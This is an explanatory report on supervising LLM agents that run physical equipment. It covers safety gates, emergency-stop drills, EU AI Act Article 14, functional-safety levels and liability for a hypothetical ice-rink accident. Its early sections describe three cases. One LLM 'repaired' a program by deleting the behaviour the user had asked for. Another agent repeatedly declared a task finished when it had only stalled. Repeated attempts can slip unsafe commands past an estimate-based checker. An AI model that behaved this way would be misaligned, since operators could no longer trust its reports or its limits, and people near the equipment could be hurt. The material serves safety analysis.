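In Wactorz, a system for homes, laboratories and factories, an LLM writes small programs meant to run for months. Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues argue in *Wactorz* (2026) that classical process supervision makes such code "safe enough to run unattended". Each program signals every ten seconds that it is still running. If one crashes, a software supervisor restarts only that program, with its saved data. After repeated errors, the LLM rewrites the program using the existing code and the error message. A check before the code runs also blocks some dangerous operations.

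The evidence is one recorded demonstration. The user asked for a program that turned on a lamp when a camera detected a person, and then for another that counted the detections and deliberately divided by zero when the count reached 10. The second program failed three times in four seconds, and the LLM repaired it. The count continued to 11 and 12 while the lamp kept working. The run took less than four minutes and cost $0.13.

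However, the LLM had repaired the program by removing the division the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that such a repair keeps a program running but may not preserve its purpose. Suppose a program in the dairy crashes whenever the level sensor returns an error. Deleting the level check would stop the crashes, but the pump would then fill the tank without checking the level.

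Wactorz differs from Simplex mainly in that it replaces failed code with more model-written code, rather than switching to a simple controller that engineers have verified. Kasnesis and colleagues report no success rates for these repairs, and they say that the check before the code runs can miss dangerous code, such as a file deletion written in an unusual way. Their demonstration supports only the claim that supervision can keep model-written code running. That may be enough for a lamp, but a pump also needs limits that the repair can't change.

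### How a correct limit can still fail

Wang and colleagues point out that a script can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment. When their agent tried to cancel magnetic interference, it repeatedly declared that it had finished when its method had merely stopped improving, a mistake it could make without exceeding any hardware limit. The operators had to redirect it.

A faulty sensor can defeat a correct rule. If the dairy's level sensor sticks at 1.2 m, the barrier function will permit a rise of 8 cm a minute until the tank overflows. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a better rule can't solve this. Take two states that require different decisions, such as a half-empty tank and a full one. Let m be the chance that the gate permits something unsafe, r the chance that it refuses when it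 should be useful, and δ how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

m + r + δ ≥ 1

With the sensor stuck, δ is 0, so a gate that allows filling 90% of the time when the tank is half empty (r = 0.1) must also allow it at least 90% of the time when the tank is full. The practical solution is to add a second sensor, which increases δ.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a check that relies on an estimate, such as a second model's opinion of whether a command is safe. If the check wrongly passes 5% of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, an agent that tries ten different unsafe commands has a 40% chance of getting one through. With 50 tries, the chance is 92%. This can happen without any bad intent, because agents routinely try again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues address this by having the gate work out the whole set of safe actions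 before it sees a proposal, so that extra attempts don't add to the risk of that decision.

Commands that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In the trapped-ion laboratory, several channels can feed the same laser beam. Even if each stays within its own power limit, the total can be too high unless an operator has also set a limit for the sum. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed software that checks proposed security measures as a group. In test workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions, it never activated measures that conflicted with each other. But the software relies on a table of known conflicts, which has to be complete.

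Somebody also has to choose the thresholds, and a cautious choice isn't always safer. In a 1995 study for the F-16 system, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up, so that the system wouldn't interfere with a pilot who was about to act. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Similarly, if a dairy's pump keeps stopping for no reason, someone may disconnect the float switch.

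### What people still have to do

Built-in limits remove the need to approve each command, but people still have to set the limits and keep them current. In the trapped-ion system, the gate stores its past approvals of scripts. If operators tighten a limit, they must cancel the old approvals manually, or an earlier script could run under the looser rule. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* notes that software can help extract plant data from engineering documents, but people still need to review anything critical to safety.

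People also handle exceptions, such as a new device that has no limits yet. It is better for the system to log ordinary refusals and alert someone only when they repeat or when the fallback takes over. If every refusal produced a message, the operator would be back to reading requests all day.

Deciding when to restart is separate from deciding when to stop. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an unlatched system, which returns control as soon as the state is safe, from a latched one, which waits for a further condition, such as a person's assessment of the problem. The F-16 system returns control once the jet is clear of the ground, because the danger has passed. When the float switch cuts off the dairy's pump, the cause is still unknown, and an automatic restart could fill the tank to the brim repeatedly. The pump should therefore stay off until someone has found out why the water got that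 high.

### Why a stop has to be rehearsed

An emergency stop may go unused for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until someone needs it. It may also be unclear what "stop" applies to when the system is an AI agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling the model to stop does little if its tools still work. It recommends a stand-down drill, which checks that a stopped agent has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. If several agents work as a team, they need to be tested together.

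Some features that make a system reliable also make it harder to stop. After a reboot, Wactorz brings back every program it has created, so switching the computer off and on again would not stop a faulty one for long. In the trapped-ion laboratory, permissions that a person has issued can remain valid across sessions until someone revokes them.

The dairy could run its drill while the agent is filling the tank. Someone presses the stop while a colleague watches the pump instead of the agent's messages. They then try to send a command with the agent's old credentials, check that no queued or scheduled command arrives later, and restart the computer to see what starts up again. They should also check how the stop affects the process. Cutting power to the pump is safe, but cutting power to a cooling system could ruin the milk, so the stop for that system has to transfer control to a fallback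 controller. The dairy should repeat the drill whenever it changes the agent's software, its permissions or the equipment it can reach.

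## What human oversight do law and official guidance require?

A dairy that practices stopping its AI agent is probably doing more than the law requires. The most detailed official advice on AI in industrial plants is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act has a strict-sounding article on human oversight, but in July 2026 the EU postponed that article, so it won't apply to any equipment before December 2027.

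The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them at work.

| Rule | Whom it concerns | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI in operational technology, from the US, Australia and allies | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | No | Published 3 December 2025 |
| Guidance on AI agents, from six of the same agencies | Organisations that build or use agents | No | Published 1 May 2026 |
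| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that supply "high-impact" AI | Yes | Since 22 January 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | Yes | From 20 January 2027, with additions for AI due by 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | Providers and deployers | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | Yes | From 2 August 2028 |

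EU law already requires providers and deployers of AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, including in ordinary workplaces. The 2026 amendments clarify that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. An office manager who supervises an AI agent that controls the heating should therefore get some help in understanding it, but a short course might be enough.

### What the security agencies advise

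In December 2025, CISA and its partners from seven countries issued guidance for organisations such as waterworks and power companies. The guidance is voluntary, as its disclaimer states.

Its firmest advice is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The agencies give two main reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and an LLM can hallucinate, giving operators false information that could lead to unsafe conditions or damaged equipment. The second reason applies even when a person makes the final decision. The agencies also note that LLMs are often opaque, so an auditor may be unable to work out why one made a decision. They consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for OT.

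More reliable models would weaken the first two reasons, but not necessarily the third. The guidance also leaves the scope of a "safety decision" unclear. "Safety" means physical safety throughout the document, so an emergency shutdown clearly counts. A small change to the chlorine dose in drinking water is harder to classify, because it is usually routine but dangerous if badly wrong.

For control in general, the agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They cite safety concerns and delays, and warn that problems can escalate before an operator notices. NSA's (2025) summary of the guidance recommends a human in the loop for critical decisions, which is easier to achieve than having a person approve every command.

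Where AI updates the control logic itself, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, and changes of state to create points where a person can intervene. For example, if a model rewrites the pumping schedule at a waterworks, the software could wait for an operator's approval when the new schedule would take the pressure outside a set band, when two gauges give different readings, or when it would start a pump that has been on standby. The operator would then see only the unusual requests, which would be a few instead of hundreds.

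Operators should also decide in advance when to return to non-AI control. For example, the waterworks could switch back to its conventional schedule whenever the model's pressure forecasts have been off by more than 10% for an hour. The agencies leave the thresholds to each operator.

The logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. If the model uses a technician's login, an investigator will see the model's setpoint changes recorded as the technician's.

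The agencies say staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel. Staff should also know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so the agencies tell operators to find out what that AI does and to negotiate the ability to switch it off.

The same agencies, apart from the FBI and those of Germany and the Netherlands, have since published advice on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the advice is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, a much wider audience than critical infrastructure. A&O Shearman also reports that the advice lists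 reduced accountability among the risks and recommends starting with lower-risk tasks.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the five-paragraph text as amended in July 2026.

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The article emphasises risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so oversight is not supposed to make up for a badly designed system.

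The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the supervising person to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the last column are for a model that sets chlorine doses.

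| Clause | What the person must be able to do | Example at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Find out that nobody has tested the model on floodwater |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Write down a dose before seeing the model's |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Tell a proposed dose from a measured one |
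| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Set the dose by hand |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Press "stop", after which a fixed dosing rule takes over |

The fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as border control. A camera system that picks out wanted people at a station entrance could fall under this rule.

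Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. Clause 4(e) is demanding for physical equipment because a provider may have to supply a fallback controller to meet it. Clause 4(b) is much weaker because it requires only that people can remain aware of automation bias, not that they catch any particular share of errors.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That support should arguably include enough time to judge each request.

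This leaves companies a lot to interpret. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written more than 30 pages on this single article in its *Human oversight guideline*.

### Which equipment counts as high-risk?

One of the two ways equipment can become high-risk is through the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that these are included because failures there could endanger people's lives on a large scale.

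The other route is through product law. The AI must be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that certain EU laws cover, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an independent body to carry out the product's conformity assessment.

Both depend on what counts as a safety component, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for comfort, convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

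Because of that last condition, a provider can't avoid the rules just by calling its product a convenience. The European Commission gives the example of AI that times a lift's doors. It may be meant to move people efficiently, but it can injure someone if it malfunctions. AI that recommends music in a toy has no safety function and can't hurt anyone by failing.

Infrastructure is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists draft examples:

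- **High-risk:** an AI pressure sensor for drinking water, a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, and a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic
- **Not high-risk:** a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, robots that patrol a heating plant and only detect problems, and a system that warns a grid operator of likely power cuts

The Commission excludes the pipeline tool partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. That is a good reason, and it gives companies an incentive to keep such systems.

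The Commission's reasoning about the power-cut warnings is less convincing. A missing warning can do harm, as it did in the simulated timber kiln, even if, as the Commission points out, a false warning doesn't cause a power cut. The examples also seem hard to reconcile. Software is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. A provider could probably describe the same program either way.

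The examples accompany draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway", because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

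### Why the dates moved

The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the final vote.

A provider that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A dosing controller launched in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

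It isn't obvious what counts as a significant change for an LLM. Replacing the model with a newer one could completely alter the system's behaviour without any change to its wiring or screens.

### Machines that change after delivery

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It has special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

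- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, it must be possible to record data on its safety-related decisions, and to keep the data for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise from foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour. If a self-evolving component uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body has to assess it before sale.

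These requirements rely more on fixed limits than on an attentive person. The first must be met even if nobody is watching, and only the third clearly requires human intervention.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". An LLM doesn't change by itself once its developer has finished training it, so a manufacturer could argue that the requirements don't apply. But an agent that saves lessons from past jobs and puts them in its next prompt will behave differently as those lessons accumulate. It would be odd to exempt that agent just because its underlying model hasn't changed.

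Under the 2026 amendments, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the requirements in the AI Act, including human oversight. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament wanted to treat other products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the same way. Member states objected in the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) that this would largely exempt those products from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. The final law moved only machinery and added the deadline, which addresses much of the objection. But if the Commission misses the deadline, Article 14 won't apply to machines in the meantime.

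### How reliable does a safety function have to be?

Engineers had rules for dangerous equipment long before AI laws existed. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Companies usually follow such standards voluntarily, though laws and contracts can make them hard to avoid.

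IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels allow these failure rates:

| Level | Must fail in fewer than | Faultless trials needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
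| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A supervisor who catches 80% of errors misses one in five, which is too many to meet even the lowest level. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did far worse. An approval step alone is therefore a poor substitute for a shutdown system.

Passing 300 trials wouldn't be enough to certify an LLM. The trials would have to resemble real emergencies and be repeated for each new version, and the standard also governs how engineers design and check the software. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that most international standards for AI were written with office IT in mind.

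### South Korea's rules already apply

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI. This is AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights and is used in listed fields, including energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and medical devices. Businesses that supply such AI must manage its risks, protect users, keep records and arrange for people to supervise it.

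The Korean list is similar to the EU's, but it doesn't depend on whether the AI is a "safety component", so it may cover some systems that the EU leaves out. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year of enforcement.

### A thermostat, a waterworks and a robot

Article 14 almost certainly doesn't apply to an LLM that chooses the temperature in a European home, so the household can let the model act without human approval. The thermostat is for comfort, and a home is not critical infrastructure. The thermostat's Wi-Fi radio might need an independent assessment, but since the 2026 amendments, an assessment needed only for something like radio interference doesn't make a product high-risk. Article 14 might apply if the model also controlled the flame in a gas boiler, because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

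A waterworks model that only predicts when pumps will need servicing is probably not high-risk if the existing alarms work without it. A model that sets the chlorine dose probably is high-risk, because a malfunction could make people ill. The Commission's draft examples don't include this case, and a provider might argue that an independent chlorine monitor would stop the pump before anyone was harmed.

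If the dosing model is high-risk, the waterworks needs trained people with the authority to override it and a way to stop it that leaves the water safe to drink. A company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, so a waterworks that connects an ordinary LLM to its dosing pumps would also have to meet the design requirements. The original provider must normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The waterworks should therefore read that provider's terms before connecting the model.

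In the US or Australia, the same waterworks could treat the security agencies' advice as optional, though drinking water laws would still apply. If it followed the advice, it would probably use the LLM for tasks such as searching maintenance records and not for dosing decisions.

A factory robot might have two AI systems. An LLM reads work orders and decides which part the arm should pick up, and a camera system stops the arm when someone enters its cell. The camera system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. If it is also self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess it.

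Whether the LLM is a safety component depends on the system around it. If a conventional controller limits the arm's speed, force and position whatever the LLM requests, a bad choice of part wastes time but shouldn't hurt anyone. If the LLM can change those limits, its failure could injure a worker, so it is a safety component too. A factory that adds an LLM to an existing robot should check whether the LLM can change these limits, because a modification that creates a new hazard can give the factory the manufacturer's legal duties.

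In none of the three cases does EU law require a person to approve each action.

### Can an oversight rule make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. That person is also convenient to blame afterwards, although liability law determines separately who pays for the harm.

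Green wants institutions to justify a system before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that it relies on providers and deployers as well as the human overseer. Providers must manage risks, make their systems accurate and robust, and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers must choose, train and support the overseers. Read literally, Article 14 even rules out the systems Green worries about, because a provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee.

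The reply is right about who has the duties, but it doesn't fully answer Green, because the Act doesn't specify how to demonstrate that oversight is effective. A provider could supply a clear screen, a manual and a stop button without measuring how many errors operators catch. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure also generally assess their own compliance.

Green was writing about decisions such as who receives a benefit, which often have no physical limit as a backup, while equipment can have one. His criticism is strongest where a company offers a human supervisor instead of a physical limit. Regulators could test whether people can oversee a system by asking its provider how often supervisors catch planted errors and how quickly they take control in practice runs. Such evidence would be much harder to produce for a system that people can't really oversee.

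## Who answers for harm when control is shared?

Even a supervisor who does well in tests will eventually approve something harmful. Suppose a company uses an LLM agent to manage the ventilation in several leisure centres. One January evening, the agent proposes closing the outdoor-air damper at an ice rink to save heat. An operator at the end of a long shift, who has forty requests to review that hour, approves it after six seconds. The ice resurfacer has a badly tuned propane engine that gives off carbon monoxide. With the damper closed, the gas builds up in the hall, and nine skaters need hospital treatment.

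The operator's screen showed the expected energy saving. A carbon monoxide meter hung in the hall, but its readings were not sent to the screen or the model. The company had set no minimum opening for the damper because it relied on the approval step.

Asking who is responsible for such an accident can mean asking who caused it, who deserves blame, or who must pay, and these can be different people.

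Harm usually has many causes. The skaters would have been fine if a mechanic had tuned the engine, the model had left the damper alone, the operator had refused, or the company had set a minimum opening. But a person who caused harm deserves blame only if they also had a fair chance to understand the situation and act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some kinds of legal liability need only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A manufacturer can therefore owe the skaters money even if nobody who worked there deserves blame.

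### Machines that nobody controls enough

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge, separates these cases. It describes how the device will behave, which gives the operator enough control to be responsible for the results.

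Machines that learn during use don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and the operator couldn't have predicted it either. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either, and calls such cases responsibility gaps.

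Most LLMs don't keep learning after delivery, which weakens the argument somewhat. But Matthias also notes that engineers can't read what a neural network has learned and must infer it from tests, which is largely true of LLMs. No manual could list all the circumstances in which the rink's agent will propose closing a damper.

The obvious objection is that somebody chose to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, and who must answer for the result despite being unable to predict it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, people at the leisure company could have known that shutting off fresh air is dangerous in a hall where an engine runs, even if they didn't foresee this particular proposal.

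Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate question from responsibility for what the lift did that day. He also argues that society can't do without learning machines, so we have little choice about using them. That may be true of planetary exploration, one of his examples, but a rink can manage its air without them, using a timer and a carbon monoxide alarm.

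The gap therefore seems to remain only where people took sensible precautions and the machine still did something they couldn't have foreseen. Society already deals with accidents that are nobody's fault. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm, partly because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and everyone shares the cost through taxes or insurance. Insurance could pay the skaters in the same way.

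### Blaming the nearest person

Perhaps more often, the public blames the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the automation gave the pilots primary control and removed some of its usual protections. One pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The pilots could have recovered by lowering the nose, but the aircraft made this hard to work out. At extreme angles the computer rejected the readings as invalid, which stopped the stall warning. Whenever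 a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The official French report described a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that certification encourages this focus, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the aircraft still crashes, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

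In May 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" and convicted them of involuntary manslaughter, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Each received the maximum fine of €225,000. The companies had blamed pilot error, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023. Both said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Airbus' statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026), notes that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions.

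Elish was writing about public blame rather than legal liability, so the conviction doesn't refute the argument. But it suggests that responsibility can shift away from the operator during a slow inquiry, although this one has taken almost 17 years and isn't over. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicised accident, and contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians.

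When the rink accident became news the next morning, the company could truthfully say that the agent had only proposed the action and that a trained person had approved it. That account would be unfair to an operator who had six seconds to decide and no carbon monoxide reading. But the idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse every operator. If the screen had displayed a carbon monoxide alarm and the operator had clicked past it, the operator would deserve much more of the blame.

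### What counts as meaningful control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define the kind of control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted to require such control without having a detailed account of it. Putting a person in the loop isn't enough, since that person's task may be to press a button whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

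Tracking means that a system responds to the human reasons that matter and to the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour would change in the right way if those facts were different. One image classifier failed to do this. It seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had only learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it gave the wrong answer when shown a husky in the snow.

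The rink's agent fails this condition. It responded to the cost of heat, but it had no carbon monoxide reading, so it would have made the same proposal at any level of the gas. The condition does not specify whose reasons should count. The owner wants lower bills and the skaters need clean air. Both are human reasons, so somebody has to decide which takes priority before an engineer can test for tracking.

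Tracing means that people can follow the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who can understand the system and answer for it. The operator is a poor candidate because they had no way of knowing that the model lacked the carbon monoxide reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system lets them do their job properly, but designers also have to make that check possible. An operator who had complained about the workload and the missing readings would bear very little blame.

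A better candidate is the manager who decided that an approval step could replace a minimum opening. If that manager understood the arrangement, the harm can be traced to that decision. If nobody in the company understood it, the system failed the tracing condition from the day it was switched on. A company can check whether anyone understands the arrangement before an accident happens, which makes the condition more useful in practice than a theory about whom to blame afterwards.

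### Without the approval step, or with the wrong limit

If the agent had closed the damper by itself, the skaters would probably have been no worse off, because an operator who spends six seconds on each of forty requests catches few errors. But accountability would have been clearer, since the company couldn't have blamed the operator. The managers would have had to defend their decision to let an LLM shut off the fresh air without any limit. They would deserve more blame if they had removed a review that worked.

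Now suppose an engineer had set a minimum opening of 5%, copied from a rink with an electric resurfacing machine, and the agent and the operator both stayed within that limit. The operator now has a good excuse, because relying on an approved limit is reasonable. The harm traces back to the engineer's decision, which the engineer made without time pressure and could have checked. But the engineer could become a crumple zone too, for instance if the rink had never told anyone that its machine burned propane.

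| Version of the accident | Who is likely to get the blame at first | Where more of it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves one of forty requests | The operator | Managers who set the workload and allowed the damper to close fully |
| No approval step | "The AI" or the company that sold it | Managers who let it act without a limit |
| Minimum opening set too low | The engineer | The engineer, or whoever withheld the facts about the machine |

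The agent's seller may share the blame in all three versions, for example if it designed the screen or advertised the approval step as sufficient protection. In many cases, though, the skaters can get compensation without proving that anyone was to blame.

### Who has to pay under the new EU rules?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on defective products. It covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, a start date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved one day earlier. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This matters for an agent whose provider keeps changing the model.

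Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Software, including cloud services, now counts as a product, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

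The skaters could claim for their injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm. The leisure company couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim under it. Even they can't claim for property used exclusively for work.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's foreseeable use, its connections to other products, and any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. The skaters might argue that an agent sold for public buildings shouldn't be able to cut off the fresh air in an occupied hall.

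They would struggle to prove this without seeing inside the system, so the directive gives them some help:

- **Disclosure.** If the skaters present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
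- **Presumed cause.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant may find it hard to establish an "obvious malfunction" because the agent's proposal was fluent and plausible. The rule on technical complexity looks more promising. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this would be hard to argue for hallucination or missing sensor data, which are well known. Jones Day reports that Finland's draft law omits this defence, while the Swedish and German drafts keep it.

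The operator's approval would not protect the manufacturer, because under Article 13 a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product. The skaters could therefore claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which might then try to recover part of it from the leisure company under national law.

The leisure company could itself count as the manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, and possibly if it substantially modified one it bought. Otherwise, the skaters would have to base a claim against it on something else, such as negligence, and those rules differ between countries. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have dealt with such claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, Members of the European Parliament were divided over whether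 to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

A directive generally binds companies only through national law, and many countries are late. An autumn count in Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished putting the directive into national law. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.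 An injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

The UK is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, and expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Records that lead back to a decision

Whether the skaters win may depend on what the system recorded. Official guidance for industrial plants already recommends logging the AI's actions under its own identity, but an investigator at the rink would need more information than that.

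| Record | What it would reveal about the rink |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with times | The model had no carbon monoxide reading |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether a recent update had changed the agent's behaviour |
| Command as the software sent it | When the damper received the order to close, and how far |
| Limits in force, and who last changed them | Nobody had set a minimum opening |
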